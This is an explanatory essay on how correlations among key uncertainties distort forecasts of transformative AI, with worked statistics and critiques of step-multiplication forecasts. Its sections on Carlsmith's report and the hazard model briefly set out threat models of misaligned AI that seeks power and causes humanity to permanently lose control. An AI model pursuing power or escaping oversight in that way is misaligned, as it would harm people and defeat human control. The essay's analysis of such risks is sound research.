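# Hidden correlation among the key uncertainties used to forecast transformative AI

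## The five uncertainties and what correlation between them means

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts of when it will arrive, and of how the years around its arrival will go, usually depend on a few uncertain quantities. Five recur: the growth of the computing power behind AI, the improvement of AI methods, the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the difficulty of making an advanced AI pursue the aims its makers intend, and the number of leading developers. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

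The five quantities may be correlated, so it may be a mistake to estimate a range for each one independently. An investment boom could speed up progress in both computing power and methods, and whatever makes human-level AI easy to build may also make it easy to improve. To the extent that such links exist, there are fewer than five independent uncertainties, and a forecaster who overlooks the links will misjudge the overall uncertainty.

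### What each quantity measures

Compute scaling, the growth in the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train and run AI, is the best documented of the five. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Forecasters who cite compute growth may instead mean a slower trend. The combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys grows by only 49 percent a year. Many timelines start from compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes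 the usual method, which is to choose an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and project when developers will have enough compute to match it.

Algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, brings that date closer by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that this progress, in which he includes better training data, runs at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The published estimates he collected range more widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it would grow fiftyfold a year if the central figures for both were right.

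Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one, so its meaning depends on which two levels are chosen. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in 2014 as the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, with minutes to days as fast and decades to centuries as slow. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The two measures can differ if AI improves rapidly inside a laboratory that has released nothing. A recent model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures from an "Automated Coder", which automates machine learning engineering, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, a gap of 18 months at full speed. Under any of these definitions, takeoff speed matters mainly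 for how the transition goes, because it determines how long people have to notice a problem and respond.

Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. It has no unit or trend line, so forecasts tend to include it indirectly, through the chance of a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same takeoff model as *Agreements Have a Clock* and interprets the danger as misalignment. Hazard accumulates as the takeoff proceeds, and safety knowledge reduces it. A lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. If alignment turned out to be hard, the same 5 percent would presumably provide less protection. Alignment difficulty could also delay transformative AI if developers slowed down because of it.

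The last quantity, lab concentration, is how far one or a few developers hold frontier AI ability. On one measure, the leaders are close together. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a combined capability index in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so the gap is less than two months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability in October 2026. Concentration affects how the arrival of transformative AI goes, because a developer with a long lead has room to pause, while one with rivals two months behind may feel that it doesn't. Concentration also affects when transformative AI arrives, because a few companies pay for so much of the frontier's compute that compute scaling depends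 in part on which companies are in the race. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Correlation, shared variance and common causes

A correlation, r, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. At +1, a high value of one always comes with a correspondingly high value of the other; at −1, it always comes with a correspondingly low value; and at 0, there is no straight-line relationship. The square of r is the shared variance, the fraction of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If r is 0.5, the shared variance is 0.25, so learning one quantity removes a quarter of the variance in the other and reduces its standard deviation by only 13 percent.

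You can't tell from r alone why two quantities move together. One may drive the other, or both may have a common cause, as hot weather raises both ice cream sales and sunburn without either affecting the other. If a hidden factor correlates at 0.7 with each of two quantities, and nothing else connects them, the two will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. So two quantities would correlate at about 0.5 if a single shared source produced about half the variation in each. In AI, money is an obvious candidate for that source, because the same investment pays for chips and for the researchers who improve the algorithms.

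Shared resources can also make two quantities negatively correlated. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, a paper on human cognition, contrasts mechanisms that improve two performances together with mechanisms that improve one while worsening the other. The takeoff model just described has both. More chips allow more capability research and more safety research, so the two are positively correlated across futures that differ in total chip supply. When the supply is fixed, a chip used for capability research can't be used for safety research, so the correlation is negative. A forecaster estimating the correlation between two of the five quantities therefore has to specify what else can vary.

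### Three kinds of link

Forecasters often combine several uncertain inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation. They run a model thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its assumed range, and treat the spread of the results as the forecast. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, a guide for risk analysts, gives the example of a household budget that includes both a mortgage rate and a general interest rate. If the two rates are drawn separately, some runs will pair a very low mortgage rate with a very high interest rate. That combination does not occur, so the analyst has to correlate the draws. The link between the two rates is an example of within-forecast correlation, in which two quantities move together across the futures that one forecaster or model considers possible. A forecaster can also assume such a correlation without using software, for example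 by thinking, "if AGI is cheap to build, takeoff will be fast."

Between-forecaster correlation describes how people's forecasts for different questions vary together. Suppose a local newspaper columnist predicts both a hard winter and a cup win for the town's football club. Readers who trust the columnist will give high odds to both, and everyone else will give low odds to both. A poll of the town would then find a strong correlation between the two forecasts, but this would not be evidence that cold weather helps the team.

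Quantities can also overlap by definition, when one is partly defined or measured through another. Body mass index, for example, is weight divided by the square of height, so it rises with weight by definition. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a saving in compute, so if they misjudge how much compute went into a model, their estimate of progress will be wrong too. Takeoff speed can also overlap with a timeline. If the timeline runs to superintelligence and the takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence, then for any given AGI date, a slower takeoff means a later date for superintelligence.

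### Why one kind does not imply another

A survey that asks each expert for one number per question can show how experts differ, but not how any one of them thinks the quantities are related. This problem is well known in psychology, and *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, because some people are better typists, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Both correlations are real, even though they have opposite signs. In other cases the two correlations agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, which rise together both across people and in one growing child. Agreement therefore has to be checked for each pair of quantities, which is difficult for forecasts because a person's beliefs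 are much harder to track over time than a child's weight.

Correlation within one person's uncertainty can also be mistaken for correlation across people. Donzallaz and colleagues re-examined a case in which researchers had found correlations of around −0.70 between two measures estimated from people's reaction times, even though the true correlation across people was zero. When the estimate of one measure was too high for a person, the estimate of the other tended to be too low, and these errors produced an apparent correlation across people. Something similar could happen in a survey on AI. An expert who is unsure may answer every question with a single vivid scenario in mind, and the answers will then fit that scenario, even if the expert would have had a different one in mind a week earlier.

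The more common worry is that forecasters' answers correlate because they borrow from one another or from the same sources. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Some forecasters borrow openly. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wording for disclosing this, including an example in which the speaker adopts the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, the researcher behind a well-known 2020 report that used the brain as its anchor. But forecasters can't always tell how much they have borrowed. One who commented on *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities close to a personal, non-deferring view to avoid "deference cascades", but finds it difficult to separate that view from a deferring one after so many conversations with other people. If a thousand readers take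 both their timeline and their takeoff speed from the same essay, their answers will correlate almost perfectly, even though the two may not be linked in reality.

Views on these uncertainties come in bundles. Sarma and colleagues define AGI a little differently, as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In their typology, "scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s and expect AI-driven research to shorten the takeoff. People who think that current methods need targeted additions expect AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s and a gradual takeoff. Sarma and colleagues caution that these are ideal types. The views in each bundle are also not logically tied, since reaching AGI soon does not imply that progress beyond it will be abrupt.

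A survey can also miss a correlation that is present in every forecast. Suppose every member of a panel believes that cheap AGI would mean fast takeoff, and they all give the same central estimates for AGI's cost and takeoff speed. Each forecast would contain a strong correlation, but the survey would show none because the estimates don't vary between members. Even a correlation within a forecast doesn't establish that the link is real, since it reflects one modeller's belief, which may be wrong.

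### Counting the effective dimensions

Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten separate correlations are hard to take in. The effective number of dimensions summarizes them in a single figure. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) defines it as the number of unrelated dimensions, all with equal variance, that would be equivalent to the correlated set. It need not be a whole number.

The calculation starts from the correlation matrix, a square table that holds the correlation of every quantity with every other and has ones down its diagonal. Picture thousands of simulated futures as a cloud of points, with one axis for each quantity and each axis scaled to the same spread. If the quantities are independent the cloud is round. If they correlate it stretches, like a rugby ball. An eigenvalue of the matrix is the variance of the cloud along one of its own natural directions: a large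 eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which the cloud is long, a small one to a direction in which it is thin. There are as many eigenvalues as quantities, and they always add up to that number. Writing them as λ₁ to λₙ,

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

With n independent quantities, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives n. With perfect correlation, one eigenvalue is n, the rest are 0, and the formula gives 1. In Del Giudice's intermediate case, four variables form two pairs, identical within each pair and unrelated across pairs. Their eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the formula gives exactly 2. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the same formula, under the name "participation ratio", to summarise how 12,442 survey respondents answered 15 questions. A value near 15 would mean that the answers vary separately, and a value near 1 that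 they all reflect one general tendency.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every pair among the five AI quantities correlates at r = 0.5. One eigenvalue is then 1 + (n−1)r = 3, along the direction in which all five quantities rise and fall together. The other four are each 1 − r = 0.5. The five eigenvalues sum to 5 and their squares sum to 9 + 4 × 0.25 = 10, so the effective number of uncertainties is 5²/10 = 2.5. For equal correlations, the formula reduces to n/(1 + (n−1)r²).

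Positive correlation also widens the spread of a forecast that adds up five quantities. If each quantity has a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 5 under independence. Correlation adds r for each of the 20 ordered pairs, so r = 0.5 raises the variance to 15 and multiplies the standard deviation by √3, or about 1.7. The table repeats this calculation and the earlier one for other values of r. All of its figures are illustrative.

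| Correlation of every pair (r) | Shared variance (r²) | Effective number out of five | Standard deviation of the sum, relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The row for r = 0.2 shows that even weak correlations widen the spread of the total by a third, though they barely reduce the count and many analysts would ignore them.

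Del Giudice describes the formula above for the effective number as a conservative choice among several. His general-purpose alternative, which gives less weight to the largest eigenvalue, would put the same five quantities at about 3.4. Both formulas measure only linear relationships, so they may partly miss a link that appears past some threshold, such as a takeoff that turns fast only once AI can automate research. The estimate depends on sample size too, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) also stresses. Small samples make the effective number too low, and noisy answers make it too high because noise weakens the correlations.

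### What hangs on the answer

Correlation most directly affects the width of a forecast. If the inputs tend to push the date in the same direction together, a model that draws them independently will report a range that is too narrow. But if one quantity brings the date forward and another delays it, a positive correlation between them makes their effects cancel and narrows the range. The effective number doesn't show whether correlation widens or narrows the range, because it depends on r squared. Since experts find it hard to put a figure on r, Vose Software suggests running the model twice, once with the correlations that make the output as wide as possible and once with those that make it as narrow as possible. The right answer lies between the two, provided the rest of the model is sound.

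Correlation also limits how much several signs of early AGI can tell us together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often has a remarkably low ceiling. For n equally reliable sources whose errors all have the same correlation r, the equivalent number is n/(1 + (n−1)r). At r = 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth just under 2. The 1.7 differs from 2.5 because it measures how precisely several sources pin down one quantity, while 2.5 measures how many ways several quantities can vary. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, concluded that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

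*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months. Ho's survey for Epoch AI found that estimates of this sort tend to share the same defects: uncertain figures for training compute, benchmarks that go out of date, and little coverage of the gains that developers make after the main training run. The close agreement between the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because errors from a shared defect do not average out.

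Correlation also changes which futures are worth planning for. If each quantity's range is split at its median into a half that a planner fears and a half that the planner does not, five quantities make 32 combinations. Under independence, the chance that all five land in the feared half is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which a government might ignore. With bell-shaped distributions and the illustrative correlation of 0.5, the chance is exactly 1 in 6. Futures with some quantities in each half are still the more likely outcome, but their probability drops from 94 percent to 67 percent.

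Planners already prepare for a range of AGI arrival dates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible and asks developers to have safety measures they could put in place at any time, in case a very capable form of AGI arrives before 2030. The difficulty of this depends on what else would be true if AGI arrived that early. If early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff and a race among many developers, measures designed for a short timeline but otherwise average conditions will fail when AGI does arrive early.

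## The forecast that multiplied ten steps to under 1 percent

If several things must all happen before AI transforms the economy, a forecaster can give each one a probability and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this with ten steps and got 0.4 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest on AI forecasts run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their "transformative AGI" must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they put at $25 an hour. This definition is more demanding than the sense of AGI used so far, and it excludes both superhuman AI that costs too much to run and cheap AI with uneven abilities.

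### Ten steps and their product

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The last column is the running product.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
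| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Each of the last five figures is the chance that a type of disruption doesn't delay transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance that it doesn't happen. The 70 percent for war, for instance, is the chance that no war causes such a delay, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that most wars would not.

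Most of the individual probabilities are not especially low. Ten steps that each had a 58 percent chance would give about the same product. For the product to reach even 10 percent, the steps would have to average 79 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that few will get a product that high. They give a much higher chance, 41 percent, by 2100, so a large part of their pessimism is about the deadline, which all ten steps share.

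### Ability and running cost by late 2026

The 60 percent for algorithms was the chance of finding methods that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. No AI of late 2026 meets that description, least of all for physical work, but progress on cognitive work has been fast. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. A forecaster starting today would probably put the chance well above 60 percent.

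The 16 percent for running cost has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a computer needs about a million operations to do the work of one brain synapse, and estimated that a human equivalent would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. The top of that range has to fall 100,000-fold to reach $25. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall would take four and a half years, until around the end of 2027. Reaching a benchmark score isn't the same as doing a job, and the cost of the hardest tasks may fall more slowly. But the starting figure also looks far too high, since nobody pays close to $250,000 an hour for the systems that now do a day's software work. Sanders said soon after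 publication that he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate, and that a cut of one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent.

If the probability for algorithms were raised to 95 percent and the one for running cost to 90 percent, with the other eight figures unchanged, the product would rise only to 3.6 percent. Robots, chip production and the derailments are still open questions, so events since 2023 have not refuted the forecast outright. Whether the other eight figures should stay unchanged depends on how the steps are related.

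### What conditional probabilities can and cannot fix

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given the first*. For ten events the rule is

P(all ten) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ given A₁ to A₉)

This holds however strongly the events are correlated. Multiplying ten unconditional probabilities, each the chance of an event when nothing is known about the others, gives the right answer only if the events are independent (or if the errors happen to cancel).

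For one of the ten steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give chip production a 51 percent chance of growing enough and electricity a 57 percent chance. They put the chance of both at 46 percent, rather than the 29 percent that independence would give, because the two needs are linked. AI that runs on little computation needs neither a huge number of chips nor a huge amount of power. The 46 percent figure implies a 90 percent chance that electricity grows enough if chip production does, and a correlation of about 0.7 between the two outcomes.

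Readers of the paper nevertheless objected that the steps are positively correlated, so the true joint probability must be higher than the product. One said that running cost and chip production would surely rise and fall together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that such factors are "massively correlated" but replied that their figures already allow for it. They said their unconditional figure for chip production would be far below 46 percent. Their reply is arithmetically correct, because anyone who accepts the ten figures and then raises the product to allow for correlation counts the correlation twice.

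When they condition on a world on track for transformative AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today and natural pandemics to be less disruptive. They also expect more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics. Fast technical progress therefore makes some later steps more likely and others less likely, so a critic who assumes that every correlation is positive will overcorrect.

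The figures may be less conditional than they are meant to be. The historical base rate for a depression is about 10 percent over twenty years, and the figure for a world on track to transformative AGI is about the same. One reader found it odd that the risk would be no different in an economy where AI was taking over much of the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they couldn't assume the AI boom would help build the chips and power plants it needs in order to begin. They condition on what would come earlier, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. That restriction is fair, although by 2026 the earlier AI is already bringing in money for a great deal of construction.

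The running-cost step seems to have the same kind of gap. Its 16 percent combines a range of estimates for how much computation AGI needs with the odds of various improvements in chips, as if the two were independent. But they may well share a cause. If efficient algorithms make AI useful early, the revenue can pay for faster chip development, so low computing needs will tend to come with good chips. Since the step succeeds mainly when both occur, a positive correlation would raise its probability above 16 percent.

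The steps also depend on when AGI arrives. Sanders said the step on fast learning is "heavily entangled" with that date, because an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn its jobs. The risk from wars and depressions depends on the date too, since they do little harm to a project that is ten years ahead of schedule. A forecaster who imagines the algorithms arriving just before the 2043 deadline will therefore give lower probabilities to the later steps than one who imagines them arriving early. Both are conditioning on "algorithms exist by 2043", but they are assuming different dates without saying so.

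More careful conditioning doesn't help if a step isn't necessary. One critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five bell-shaped quantities will be above average, and answering 1 in 32 because each of the five has to be above its own average. The correct answer is 1 in 2, since a large surplus in one can make up for shortfalls in the others. AI can have similar surpluses. The cost step succeeds whether the AI costs $24 an hour to run or 24 cents, but at 24 cents it may need a hundredth of the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rejected the comparison, and they do average over a wide range of computing needs before settling on a figure for chip production. That addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't cover events that can help as well as harm. One reader guessed that an invasion of Taiwan would have a 20 percent chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely, but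 the list of steps counts only the harm.

### Five steps at 50 percent each

Suppose, in a smaller example, that five steps must all succeed and each has a 50 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. With bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 in 6. These are the same chances given earlier for five quantities all landing in the half a planner fears. If the steps are perfectly correlated, one success guarantees the rest and the chance is 50 percent.

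The 1 in 6 comes from a model in which each step has a hidden score from a bell curve centred on zero and succeeds if that score is positive. Each score is a random draw belonging to that step alone, minus a draw that all five steps share. The shared draw can stand for the difficulty of the whole project. If all the draws come from the same bell curve, any two scores have a correlation of exactly 0.5. All five steps succeed only when the shared draw is the lowest of the six. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is exactly 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent.

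The same reasoning gives the chance of each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is 1 in 3, the chance that the first three do is 1 in 4, and so on. Dividing each chance by the one before it gives the second row of the table.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
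| Scores correlate at 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 16.7% |
| Scores correlate perfectly | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| True correlation 0.5, forecaster adjusts half as far as necessary | 50% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 67% | 7.9% |

The probabilities climb because each success is evidence that the project is easier than it looked. The bottom row shows a forecaster who understands this but makes only half of the necessary adjustment at each step. Each of those five numbers would seem reasonable to a reader, but their product is less than half the correct answer. The shortfall grows with the number of steps. With ten steps at 50 percent each and the same correlation, the correct answer is 1 in 11, or 9 percent, but this forecaster gets 1.3 percent.

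### Can people make these estimates?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss the method's best-known failure. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50 percent chance, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown some hidden strength, so his odds at the fourth should have been much better than at the first. With the illustrative correlation of 0.5, six stages at 50 percent would have given 14 percent. One election can't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the reasoning was mistaken regardless of the result.

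Defenders of step-by-step estimates point out that businesses use them all the time, but businesses can measure the conditional probabilities they multiply. A company can predict fairly well what share of its website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who open a product page by the share of those who fill a basket, and so on through payment, because it has counted how many people reached each stage. Nobody has a sample of worlds in which AGI algorithms exist and running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, so the forecaster has to imagine such a world without relying too much on present conditions.

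Sanders has done well in forecasting competitions, including a top prize in a large technology tournament, but he played this down as evidence. Most of the tournament's science and technology questions were about single events over months to a few years. Forecasting those takes a different skill from estimating the tenth event in a twenty-year chain. He and Allyn-Feuer described their figures as rough educated guesses. When Sanders asked his sharpest critic for alternative conditional probabilities, the critic declined, saying the steps were not defined clearly enough to put numbers on.

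This evidence is thin, but most of it suggests that people adjust too little. If so, multiplying steps that are mainly positively correlated probably gives too low a result, and 0.4 percent is better read as a low estimate than as a central one. The size of the error depends on correlations that nobody has measured.

### Multiplying towards a catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, used the same method for a different question in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probabilities of six steps by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. The first is that it becomes feasible to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities (65 percent), and the second is that people have strong incentives to build it (80 percent). The third is that it is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways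 than versions that do but that people will want to deploy anyway (40 percent). The fourth is that some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent). The fifth is that the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 percent), and the sixth is that this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

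Alignment difficulty is explicit in the third of these steps, but it must also affect the next two. If alignment is very hard, more systems will misbehave and people will find it harder to correct them. Under-adjusting would therefore make the risk look too small. The same error makes transformative AGI look too unlikely in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of "linear" models of AI risk. He is commenting on a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has several layers of protection and disaster requires all of them to fail, as in the Swiss cheese model used by engineers. Someone with no idea whether any given layer will hold might give each a 50 percent chance of failing, so the chance that four layers all fail would be 1 in 16. Grossi argues that the probability should be higher than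 this because the layers are related. In the bell-curve example above, four layers with a correlation of 0.5 would all fail 1 time in 5.

### Sampling the steps instead

Carlsmith's product uses one number per step, and other people would choose very different ones. Alex Bates included that disagreement in his calculation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew one answer per step from a spread of answers and multiplied the draws. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6 percent. He preferred to present the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Under that distribution, the risk in our world is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

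The result depends heavily on whether the draws for different steps are independent. Take five steps again, and suppose that for each one half of the experts answer 10 percent and the other half 90 percent. One way to simulate this is to draw every step separately, so that a single run may combine answers from five different people. Another is to draw one person and use all five of that person's answers. The two methods differ most when the same people are pessimistic about every step:

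| How the simulation draws answers | Mean of the product | Standard deviation | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 3.1% | 10 points | 0.25% |
| One person's five answers together, perfectly correlated | 29.5% | 30 points | 0.38% |

Separate draws keep the mean at the product of the average answers, which is again 0.5⁵. They also make extreme results rare, because a run that draws a high answer for one step will usually draw a low answer for another. Keeping each person's answers together gives a product of 59 percent in half of the runs and almost zero in the other half, so the mean is more than nine times as high and the spread about three times as wide. If people who gave high answers to some steps tended to give low answers to others, separate draws would instead overstate the mean and the spread.

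The last column matters because Bates's 1.6 percent comes from a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A geometric mean multiplies n values and takes the nth root, so a few values near zero lower it a lot. The correlation raises it only from 0.25 to 0.38 percent, while raising the ordinary mean from 3.1 to 29.5 percent. There are decent arguments for using the geometric mean to combine the forecasts of equally good forecasters, but it is harder to justify across possible worlds. Someone who thinks that half of the possible worlds carry a 59 percent risk and the rest carry none should insure against a 29.5 percent risk.

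Bates is right that an average can hide a split between safe worlds and dangerous ones, and a planner would want to know which kind we live in. But the shape of his distribution depends partly on how the simulation combines the steps. The correlation that would fix this is also a correlation across forecasters, so it is only indirect evidence of whether people also fail to correct their mistakes in worlds where alignment is hard.

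### A map of the dependencies

A modeller can draw the links between uncertainties so that forecasters don't have to keep them all in their heads. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises an attempt to do this for the whole debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The project extends a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. Its members reviewed the literature, talked to experts, and mapped hypotheses, disagreements and the relationships between them.

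A map like this can become a Bayesian network, in which an arrow from one question to another means that the answer to the first changes the probabilities for the second. Suppose that the computation AGI needs is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, running cost and chip production each have a 90 percent chance of success, and if it is high, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25 percent. The network gives a 41 percent chance that both succeed (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01). The forecaster can estimate the simpler probabilities for each step and calculate from them how likely chip production is to succeed once running costs have fallen (82 percent), rather than guessing that figure directly.

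A network also covers futures that a chain leaves out. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the ten-step forecast gives a probability for only one of them, the one where every answer is yes. But a network needs more estimates. A question that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their answers. And if the network is missing an arrow it should have, it wrongly assumes independence, just as a simple product would.

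The project delivered the map, an explanation of it, and a first software version that can take in probabilities. It had also planned to collect values from experts and turn the map into a quantitative model that could help with decisions, but that part did not produce a finished forecast. There is therefore no MTAIR figure to compare with 0.4 percent or 5 percent, and no measured strength for any of the arrows. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* takes up the same programme with Bayesian networks and tries to automate the modelling. Automation could save much of the labour of drawing the map, but the probability tables would still need numbers. If those numbers come from published forecasts, the network will also contain any errors in the forecasters' conditional estimates.

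## Compute and algorithmic progress when compute growth slows

To project effective compute, forecasters usually estimate compute scaling and algorithmic progress separately, then multiply their yearly growth factors or add the logarithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives separate rates of about 5-fold a year for training compute and 2- to 6-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency. Combining the rates this way correctly describes past growth, however closely the two are linked. It can give wrong results when a forecaster lowers the compute rate to model a chip shortage but leaves the algorithmic rate unchanged.

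Compute growth may well slow. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach its economic limit, about nine months, around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers added chips faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The leading labs can outpace the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute spending grows 3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and chips improve by 49 percent a year per dollar, so OpenAI can buy about 4.5 times as much compute each year. If that continued while the world's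 supply grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need all of it by about the end of 2029.

There are three reasons to expect algorithmic progress to slow when compute growth slows. First, researchers find new methods by running experiments, which need compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Second, some methods help only in very large training runs. Third, the same investment pays for both chips and researchers, so a fall in investment would leave less money for both.

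### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. A 1,000-fold gain then takes ln 1,000 / ln 12, or 2.8 years. If compute growth falls to 2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and the same gain takes 3.9 years.

Slowing from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves compute growth on a log scale, from two doublings a year to one. If algorithmic growth also halves on a log scale, it drops from 3-fold to √3, or about 1.7-fold, a year, and the gain takes 5.6 years. The delay is therefore 1.1 years if algorithmic progress is independent of compute and 2.8 years if it slows in proportion. If half of algorithmic growth depends on compute, the gain takes about 4.6 years.

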